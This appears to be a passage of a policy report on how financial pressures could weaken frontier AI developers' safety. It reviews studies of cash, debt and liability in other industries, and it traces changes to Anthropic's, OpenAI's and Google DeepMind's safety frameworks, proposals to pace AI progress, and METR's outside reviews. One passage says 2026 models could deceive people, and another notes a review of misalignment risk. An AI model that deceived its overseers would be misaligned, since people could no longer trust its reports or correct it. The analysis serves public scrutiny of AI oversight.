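Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The company also says in the filing that it may delay or withhold a model that needs more testing, which could hurt its competitive position.

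In many industries, a company with such a gap in its insurance could not operate. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that many companies are in effect barred from activities nobody will insure, because their customers insist on proof of cover. A hospital whose insurer excludes AI may therefore put off buying it, which gives developers a reason to show insurers that their models are reliable. But no general rule requires a frontier developer to have insurance before it trains or releases a model. Anthropic can pay for most accidents from its own cash, and no insurer inspects it for the risk of catastrophes it could not pay for.

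Governments sometimes act as unpaid insurers by rescuing failing companies. Trout lists the hope of a public rescue among the things that make companies careless. Large financial commitments could directly reduce a developer's caution in this way, because the more suppliers and lenders depend on its payments, the more its failure would hurt the economy and the likelier a rescue becomes. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested that the government might guarantee loans for chips, then withdrew the remark. Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres. If a rescue would wipe out the shareholders, however, they would have little reason to count on it.

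### Spending money to change the rules

Companies can also respond to a costly rule by trying to defeat it. Higher revenue makes a delay more expensive for them and gives them more money to spend on politics. If a proposed law would postpone one model by a month at a cost of $565 million, a $125 million campaign pays for itself if it lowers the law's chance of passing by 22 percentage points. If the law would postpone four such models, a reduction of less than six points would be enough.

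Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most state regulation of AI and prefers a single light national standard, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. In early 2026 Meta set aside about $65 million to help candidates friendly to the industry in state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Spending on ordinary lobbying is lower. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million lobbying the federal government on AI and many other subjects, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each.

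These sums are tiny beside the compute contracts, and industry pressure can substantially weaken regulation. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $30 million and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied against it, and the version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to in December cut the maximum penalty to $3 million and dropped the ban. Lobbying was probably not the only reason, since Hochul also wanted the law to match California's.

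The spending also shows that financial stakes don't determine whether a company supports regulation. Anthropic, which has enormous financial commitments, paid to support it, while Meta, which can fund its AI from advertising, paid to resist it. As in the race models, a company that wants to be careful may ask for a rule that also binds its rivals. Companies' positions can also change. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models. Two years later, when OpenAI was worth about ten times as much, he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". By then, the government had also changed, and American politicians worried more about China.

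#### Whether rules would protect the largest companies

Critics see self-interest in AI companies' calls for regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it used fear to obtain rules that would hold back smaller competitors. The critics are right that regulation can favour large companies. A law that cost $10 million a year to comply with would take a tenth of the revenue of a start-up with annual revenue of $100 million, but about 0.015 per cent of Anthropic's. A licensing requirement would be even harder on a start-up, which could run out of cash while waiting for approval. A limit on the speed of AI development might also protect the leading companies by making them harder to overtake.

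Smaller companies have had reason to complain about rules that the largest ones helped shape in private. In August 2026 the leading developers met officials at the White House and agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of new models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy that the government would not publish the framework.

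The charge that Anthropic supports regulation to burden start-ups fits the state laws less well. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, and most of that law's duties apply to Anthropic but not to companies with less than $500 million in revenue. But the endorsement is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a costly rule, because the law largely required what the company already did, and the maximum penalty per violation equals eight minutes of its revenue.

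## What other industries show about finances and safety

There are too few frontier developers, and their serious accidents are too rare, for statistics to show whether financial pressure makes them less careful. If such pressure raised a company's accident rate by a tenth, a researcher comparing two equally large groups of companies would need about 1,650 accidents in the less pressured group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Accident counts for airlines, factories, mines and oil wells come much closer to that number, and economists have compared safety records with finances in these industries.

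### Shortage of cash

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examined accidents at 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. It compared each airline's accidents in a given year with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) in the previous year. The lag matters because accidents cost money, which could link profits and accidents in the same year even if profits had no effect on safety. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation) was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42 at the rates of the early 1980s.

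Good managers might produce both high profits and few accidents, so Rose also compared each airline with its own long-run average. The link between profits and safety became stronger, which means lasting differences in management can't explain it. But even with roughly 980 accidents in the sample, her main estimate was only marginally significant. The link was clearest at the smaller airlines. She found no clear effect at the largest, perhaps because they can raise money more easily or because inspectors watch them more closely.

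Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, came closer to an experiment. They combined the accounts of 2,251 companies with government records of injuries at more than 25,000 workplaces from 2002 to 2009, and looked for events that suddenly changed how much cash some companies had:

- In 2004 the United States cut the tax on foreign profits that companies brought home from 35 to 5.25 per cent, a windfall for those that had such profits.
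- When lending dried up in 2007 and 2008, companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due lost cash.
- Changes in the oil price gave oil producers more or less money to spend on their other businesses.

In each case, Cohn and Wardlaw compared the affected companies' workplaces with similar ones elsewhere. Injuries fell after the windfalls and rose after the squeeze. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow, equal to about 15 per cent of a company's assets, would lower injuries by 8.4 to 11.9 per cent.

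The actual changes were smaller. The tax cut freed up money equal to about 4 per cent of the affected companies' assets, and injuries fell by about 2.4 per cent. The test based on the financial crisis is the weakest, because the two groups of workplaces differed and their injury rates had followed different trends before the crisis. The oil test covered only 150 affected workplaces. Still, the three events affected largely different companies, so a hidden factor is unlikely to have produced the same pattern each time.

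A safety team can be short of money even inside a rich company. Cohn and Wardlaw mention the 2005 explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery. BP was very profitable at the time, but investigators partly blamed the explosion on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

Whether more money makes a company safer depends on where the money comes from. When the world price of a metal rises, a mine has more cash, but every hour of production is also worth more, so delay costs more. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used such price changes to study American metal mines. According to Safety+Health's *Employers choose production over safety when business is good, Yale researcher says*, a 1 per cent higher price led to 0.15 per cent more serious injuries and deaths and 0.13 per cent more safety violations.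 But when an event increased only a mine's cash, injuries fell. In mining, then, the temptation to keep producing when prices rose outweighed the safety benefit of having more cash.

### Debt

Cohn and Wardlaw also found that when a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points, again one standard deviation, its workplaces had 5.6 per cent more injuries the following year. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5 per cent. A company's future debt did not predict its present injuries, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the borrowing. But companies choose how much to borrow, and Cohn and Wardlaw warn against treating this result as strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

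Debt also seems to affect customers' safety. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or closer to bankruptcy, were more likely to recall products and had more frequent and more severe recalls. To separate cause from correlation, they used two events that suddenly reduced cash flow across whole industries. The main weakness is that recalls are partly a company's own decision, and indebted companies have a reason to avoid expensive ones. The figures may therefore understate how many more faulty products these companies sell.

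These results could arise without owners gambling with lenders' money, because an indebted company may simply have less cash left after paying interest. In two of Cohn and Wardlaw's three tests, the same change in cash affected injuries more at companies with more debt, which suggests this explanation. The best sign of gambling is in a 1997 airline study by Georges Dionne and colleagues, which Cohn and Wardlaw cite. It found some evidence that debt affected accidents, but only at airlines that owed more than their assets were worth and whose owners therefore had little left to lose.

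Lenders may even make safety worse when they step in. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety declined after companies broke a condition of their loans, which gives lenders more say over how a company is run. Safety apparently declined because lenders pressed for lower costs. This is a reason to doubt that an AI developer's lenders would protect the public if the developer got into financial trouble.

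Not all the evidence links financial pressure to worse safety. Randall Filer and Devra Golbe found in 2003 that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small, that the study did not follow the same workplaces over time, and that spending cuts can cause injuries without violating safety rules. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes a 2020 study in which safety improved in the two years after private equity firms bought listed companies. These firms usually fund a purchase largely with debt, but they also free the company from quarterly forecasts and want it to have a clean safety record when they sell it.

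### Pressure to meet profit targets

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, studied listed companies that met stock market analysts' earnings forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents a share, on the theory that many had strained to do so. Their data covered 868 companies from 2002 to 2011.

*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), the researchers' own summary, reports that these companies had roughly 12 per cent more injuries than others. About one employee in 24 was injured each year at a typical workplace in this group, compared with one in 27 at other companies. Within the group, injuries were higher where employees produced more and where the company had cut optional spending, which includes training and supervision. Both haste and saving money seem to have played a part.

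This comparison is weaker than Cohn and Wardlaw's tests because no outside event put only some of the companies under pressure. A company that works its staff unusually hard may both reach its forecast and have more injuries, even if its managers never think about analysts. But the link was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries cost employers more, and at companies with large government contracts, which a bad safety record can put at risk. One would expect this if managers cut corners on safety mainly where doing so costs the company little.

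Later studies found similar patterns. UCLA Anderson Review reports that injuries to staff were 10 per cent higher at companies targeted by short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls. Another study found that American companies released 15 per cent more toxic material when their earnings were close to forecasts than when they were far above or below. The pollution result matters most here because it concerns harm to outsiders, and the increase is about as large as the increase in injuries.

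A later airline study complicates Rose's finding. Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, followed 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to the university, accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target, and each 10 per cent deviation in either direction was associated with a 7 per cent lower chance of an accident. This suggests that managers cut corners when doing so could determine whether the airline hit its target. Lack of money seems not to be the main cause, since the airlines furthest below their targets did not have the most accidents.

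### Escaping liability

Small oil companies in Texas could once leave the cost of cleaning up their wells to the state by going bankrupt. A 2001 law required every operator to post a bond, a guarantee that someone else will pay for the cleanup if the company does not. The insurers that sell these bonds charge more for companies with few assets or a bad record. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied the law's effects.

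Each company became subject to the rule when it renewed its yearly licence, starting in March 2002. The state had assigned the renewal dates, so Boomhower could compare companies that already needed a bond with similar ones that did not need one yet. Boomhower's online appendix shows that about 16 per cent of companies left the industry in the year the rule came in, compared with about 10 per cent that he would otherwise have expected. Nearly all of the increase came from smaller companies. The companies that remained produced about 5 per cent less.

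The environmental record also improved. Small companies that left the industry had been abandoning about nine unplugged wells per 100 leases they operated, and this fell to about three. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 24 per cent across the industry. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled, fell by 69 per cent, or by 51 per cent when Boomhower compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana. Large companies, which could already pay for the damage they did, had about as many violations as before, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). This contrast supports the theory that companies take less care when they can't pay for the harm they cause.

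Trout distinguishes how carefully a company works from how much it does, and the Texas law changed both. Part of the improvement came from better practice and part from the worst companies leaving. The evidence on blowouts is uncertain because Boomhower could not reliably match them to companies and had to rely on statewide totals from before and after the law. Given the margin of error in the comparison with Louisiana, the true fall in blowouts could be anywhere from about 5 to 97 per cent.

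### When the profit motive improved safety

When American electricity markets opened to competition around 2000, regulated utilities, which could pass their costs on to customers, sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that charged market prices for power. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with the others before and after the sales. The reactors with new owners had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and lower radiation exposure among staff, even though they produced more electricity. Critics had expected competition to make the plants more dangerous.

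Hausman thinks the reason is that a running reactor earned so much that its owner had a strong financial motive to avoid an accident that would shut it down. This is the best version of the optimists' argument about AI developers, that a valuable business gives its owner a reason to protect it. But Hausman adds that the effect depended on a strict regulator with the power to close unsafe plants, and might disappear at a plant about to shut for good.

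Researchers dispute the size of the improvement. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market Deregulation and Nuclear Safety*, corrected what they considered errors in data and method in research on unplanned shutdowns. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in a *Comment* (2019). Even on Lei and Tsai's figures, competition did not make the reactors less safe on this measure. None of these studies can measure the risk of a meltdown, the accident that matters most.

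### Which cause predicts accidents best

The table compares the main estimates. They use different measures of harm, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Cause | Change in finances | Change in harm | Evidence of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of cash (Cohn and Wardlaw) | Cash flow lower by 15% of assets | 8–12% more injuries | Fairly good |
| Low profits (Rose) | Margin lower by 7.6 points | About 8% more accidents | Moderate, and only at smaller airlines |
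| Debt (Cohn and Wardlaw) | Debt higher by 22% of assets | 5.6% more injuries | Weak to moderate |
| Profit targets (Caskey and Ozel) | Forecast met or only just beaten | About 12% more injuries | Weak to moderate |
| Escaping liability (Boomhower) | Bond becomes compulsory | 24% fewer violations, 51–69% fewer blowouts | Good for small companies, none for large |

The ability to escape liability has the largest effect. The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much larger it is, because the Texas law removed much of a problem at once, while most of the other rows describe ordinary differences between companies or years. But the law also affected small companies and not large ones, as expected in theory.

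Among companies that can pay for the harm they do, a sudden loss of cash is the best-established financial cause of accidents, but debt predicts them better. Cohn and Wardlaw followed the same workplaces from year to year and found that debt still predicted injuries, while ordinary changes in cash did not.

Apart from liability, these effects are modest. If financial pressure raised the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth, a 1 per cent chance would become 1.1 per cent. For a catastrophe that did $1 trillion of harm, that would still add $1 billion to the expected cost.

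### What carries over to AI

The direction of these effects is probably a better guide to AI developers than the size. The effects may be smaller, most obviously because the leading developers are large and, in some cases, very rich. Rose found no clear link between profits and accidents at the biggest airlines, and Anthropic, with about $250 billion in cash, has little need to save on testing. OpenAI is also large but needs new money, so the research on cash shortages applies to it more directly. The research on profit targets became relevant to Anthropic when it listed its shares. Cohn and Wardlaw found a stronger link between debt and injuries in industries with a lot of physical equipment, where companies can save money by putting off repairs. AI developers have less equipment to neglect, but they can hurry their staff much as the companies Caskey and Ozel studied did.

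Another difference suggests a larger effect among AI developers than in factories. Factory accidents are frequent enough for managers to notice when they have cut safety too much. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each additional injury costs a company about $99,000, mostly through higher wages, lost output and insurance. A developer that shortens its tests for rare catastrophes may see no consequences for years, so nothing prompts it to reverse the cut. For everyday errors, such as wrong answers or deleted files, developers get feedback as quickly as factories do, so the effect should be about the same size.

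Visible disasters can make a whole industry more careful. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, studied mines after a disaster at another mine in the same state. In the second year, accident rates were 18 to 80 per cent lower and productivity was 11 per cent lower. The lost output was worth about two and a half times as much as the extra safety, by standard estimates of the value of preventing deaths and injuries. AI has not yet had a disaster that killed many people at once, so developers have had no such shock to offset financial pressure.

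Inspectors limit how much a company can cut back on safety because they can ground an unsafe airline or close an unsafe reactor. Hausman's reassuring finding depends on that power. The EU's AI Office can order a model off the market but has few staff who can evaluate one, and the White House accord has no means of enforcement. Because inspection is weak, financial pressure should affect safety more in AI than in aviation or nuclear power, especially for tests whose results outsiders never see.

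Caskey and Ozel found that financial pressure did less damage where injuries cost employers more. This suggests that it will do more damage in AI, where courts have hardly begun to decide who is liable for harm. But a developer that takes no precautions against untraceable fraud has none to cut when money runs short. Financial pressure should therefore matter most for precautions that developers take but the law doesn't require, such as an extra month of testing for dangerous abilities.

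The Texas results apply directly to AI start-ups, which could go bankrupt after a moderately large accident. The largest developers are more like the big oil companies, which the bond rule hardly affected, when the harm is of an everyday kind. But if a catastrophe cost more than any company is worth, every developer would be in the same position as the small drillers. A bond large enough to change developers' behaviour in that case would exceed what insurers can now provide.

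The mining study may be the closest parallel to AI in late 2026, when customers wanted more computing than developers could supply. Metal mines became more dangerous when their product was most valuable, even though they also had more cash then. Similarly, a rich developer with customers waiting could have a stronger reason to hurry than a poorer one whose sales have stalled. Mines gain no lasting advantage from digging faster than their neighbours, so the effect should be larger among developers racing for the lead.

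## Published safety limits that companies loosened or made conditional

Published limits are useful evidence of how careful developers are because they are dated and their wording can be compared across versions. If financial commitments make developers less careful, we would expect developers to loosen their limits as those commitments grow, and those that need outside money to loosen them most. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest record. The company revised it eight times between September 2023 and July 2026.

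### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's original policy defined levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and listed the safeguards each level would require. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models reached a level before the safeguards were ready. It allowed itself an exception only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe.

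Anthropic widened that exception in the second version of its policy, from October 2024. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate.

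Other changes were smaller. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that in October 2024 the company also began fully assessing its models every six months instead of every three, because the shorter interval had led staff to test often rather than thoroughly. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below.

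On 14 May 2025 Anthropic decided that its next security standard, ASL-3, did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. Anthropic's reason was that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger came from users bypassing its safeguards. This may be right, but the timing is also consistent with Anthropic wanting to release a finished model on schedule, a motive that a developer with no debts would have shared.

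All these changes came before October 2025, when Anthropic began signing its largest compute contracts, so those contracts can't explain how the loosening began.

### What changed in February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) turned the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and the company wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic kept its existing protections but no longer promised, for example, to secure future models against theft by hostile states.

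An appendix describes how Anthropic will respond to competitors. It mainly concerns "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly leads | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
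| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Both promises to delay apply when Anthropic is far ahead or its competitors are careful too, so. delaying would hurt it relatively little. They don't apply in a close race with even one careless competitor, where the race models suggest the temptation to cut safety is strongest. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough. In April 2026 it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations, and described this as mostly a clarification.

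#### What Anthropic added in exchange

The new policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding. It also requires a risk report every three to six months, covering some models that Anthropic uses only internally. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

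Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company. Since late April, the trust has also been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers.

One later change, however, reduced openness. Anthropic had promised to share complete risk reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. In July it narrowed the promise to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. The rest still receive a lightly edited version.

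### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

In a post the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the February rewrite: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, American politics had turned against regulation, and a company could not meet some of the planned requirements alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called the highest level of security "currently not possible" and judged that reaching it would probably require government help.

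It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, as Anthropic found with biological weapons. By early 2026, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was clearly low. But passing did not prove that the models could help an amateur make a weapon. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous too. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

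This is a good reason to redraw a threshold, but it only weakly supports abandoning a pause. When Anthropic was unsure whether its models had crossed the earlier biological threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, and it could have promised to do the same at higher levels. Anthropic therefore needs its argument about competitors to justify most of the change. It openly argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on leading models.

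Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic was unlikely to have paused under the old rules, since it could have used the footnote about competitors. Using the footnote would have given it a reason to play down how much its own models added to the risk. The old rules also gave it a reason not to admit crossing a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause. Williams and Freund would rather a company state honestly what it will do than make a promise it would break.

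They also think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, while a risk report that admits high risk but defends the release would attract less attention. They complain that the company still mostly evaluates its own work. It could have promised a minimum number of safety staff, or required the board to approve the release of its most capable models, without losing much ground to competitors.

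Williams and Freund report that people who had trusted the pledge complained that Anthropic had let it appear more binding than it was and had failed to correct that impression. Some of these critics now doubt the replacement promises too. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers had drawn on them, so the loss of trust may extend beyond Anthropic.

Employees may also have relied on such promises. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice there, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. If a pledge to pause helped attract staff, Anthropic gained commercially from it without having to pause. Breaking a promise may make the next one less useful in recruiting, so the company has some reason to keep the current version.

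### Clauses about rivals at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made their limits depend on what competitors do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

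| Framework | What would change the company's obligations | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency | May loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A competitor passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, while pressing for regulation |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Others do not adopt similar measures | May not adopt the measures itself |
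| OpenAI, April 2025 | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but must announce it and stay more protective than the competitor |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Competitors have strong safeguards, or Anthropic clearly leads | Must delay if its own safeguards fall short |

OpenAI's clause has the clearest conditions. Before adjusting its safety limits, the company must confirm that the danger has really changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. But one careless competitor is enough for OpenAI to invoke the clause, and OpenAI makes both judgements itself.

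Under OpenAI's clause, high safeguards are the default and the company must justify lowering them. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic reversed this in 2026. It now starts from lower safeguards and promises stronger ones only if its competitors adopt them or it has a clear lead. The default matters when nobody can tell how careful competitors are, because OpenAI's safeguards should then stay high while Anthropic's may stay low.

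Google's clause is the best evidence here against a purely financial explanation, because Google made its safeguards conditional before OpenAI did, even though it can rely on advertising income. Financial pressure may have made such clauses more attractive to OpenAI and Anthropic, but a developer can want one without that pressure.

### Calls for a common speed limit

During 2026, several developers moved from promising to limit themselves towards asking for limits on all developers. In June, Anthropic warned that AI could soon begin to improve itself, and said it would discuss with governments, researchers and rivals whether a coordinated slowdown could work. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that sceptics saw the warning as a business strategy. In July, staff at frontier developers published a statement on "pacing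 the frontier", and Amodei used that phrase in the title of his September essay.

Amodei explained there why he now favoured a slower pace. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. By 2026, models could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could use the extra time well. He thought that delaying critical levels of capability by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

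Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a company pacing itself alone would lose some of that advantage.

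Karpf reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also lists OpenAI among the companies that want to pace. But a company gives up nothing by supporting a common limit until the limit exists, so these statements are weak evidence of how much revenue or speed either man's company would sacrifice.

#### Whether outside evaluators can restrain a company

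Karpf objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. Banks, by contrast, accept supervisors in their offices because the law requires it. Karpf argues that evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices for a fraction of what its employees earn might soon apply for jobs there, and that evaluators paid similar salaries would depend on people who have invested in the company.

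METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has already tested part of this objection. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined one part of the company's August report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. For a later review, METR obtained the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything, and it published a criticism of the company about two weeks before the share sale. METR has therefore been willing to contradict Anthropic, but it can't stop a release, and it works there only as long as Anthropic allows.

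#### Fourteen days or ninety

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic itself would wait 14 days as an experiment and might lengthen the wait over time. It had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of models will pass before people lose control of AI, and that research stops completely during each wait. The table extends his calculation to the waits that Amodei wants the law to require. It also shows how much revenue each wait would postpone. The revenue figures assume that each wait delays the next model by the same length of time,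 and that the model would add 10 per cent to Anthropic's monthly revenue of $5.65 billion.

| Wait per model | Time gained over six generations | Revenue postponed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | $0.26bn |
| 60 days | About 12 months | $1.1bn |
| 90 days | About 18 months | $1.7bn |

Only the longer waits would gain the year or more that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. The actual gain would be smaller than the figure in each row, because researchers could keep using older models while they waited.

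The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days partly to investor pressure. The need to pay bills is an unlikely reason, though, because Anthropic has ample cash to cover even a 90-day wait and can sell the new model to customers in the meantime.

Competition explains the gap better. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a company that alone waited 90 days after every model could soon lose its lead, but it might keep that lead if it waited only 14 days.

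Häggström replies that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. He supports a proposal called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The writer Scott Alexander argued against it in November, and Mowshowitz and the software developer Vitalik Buterin answered him.

The objection that developers could set this limit themselves is partly right. In Gan's race model, one developer that holds back alone still achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. Anthropic could also wait longer than 14 days without stopping, and it has not published a calculation showing why 14 days is the longest wait it can accept.

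Amodei proposes that companies remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have obeyed the new law, and that states be free to pass stricter rules in most areas. These parts of his proposal are hard to explain as self-interest, because a company that sought regulation mainly for protection would more likely ask for limits on both liability and state rules.

### The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

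Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. The company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, research automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and further acceleration seems likely.

Doubling here means that one year brings as much progress as two normal years. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubled progress would therefore be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year.

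In July 2026, Anthropic narrowed the definition to exclude cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing. For example, suppose progress would have slowed from a ninefold gain to a threefold gain without AI's help. AI has then doubled the rate relative to what would otherwise have happened, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains. Anthropic does not count this because overall progress is no faster than before. It wants the threshold to detect a self-reinforcing process, which it concedes has been difficult to define.

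#### What Anthropic reported and what METR found

In its August public risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

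METR read both versions and calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that METR considered the public report an understatement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by 15 July. But METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that date was low, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

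The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to measure. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain in a year instead of an 81-fold one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's central estimate in November had capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3. If the same range applied to Anthropic's example, the yearly gain could be anywhere from 17-fold to 729-fold. Anthropic was therefore right that such thresholds are hard to measure, but this does not excuse the public wording, because the company could have published the uncertainty it admitted in private.

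Outsiders can't settle the matter themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. Competition can therefore lead companies to keep safety evidence secret, as well as making delay expensive.

#### The finding of 10 November

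Five days after METR published its reviews, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about the company's expected progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

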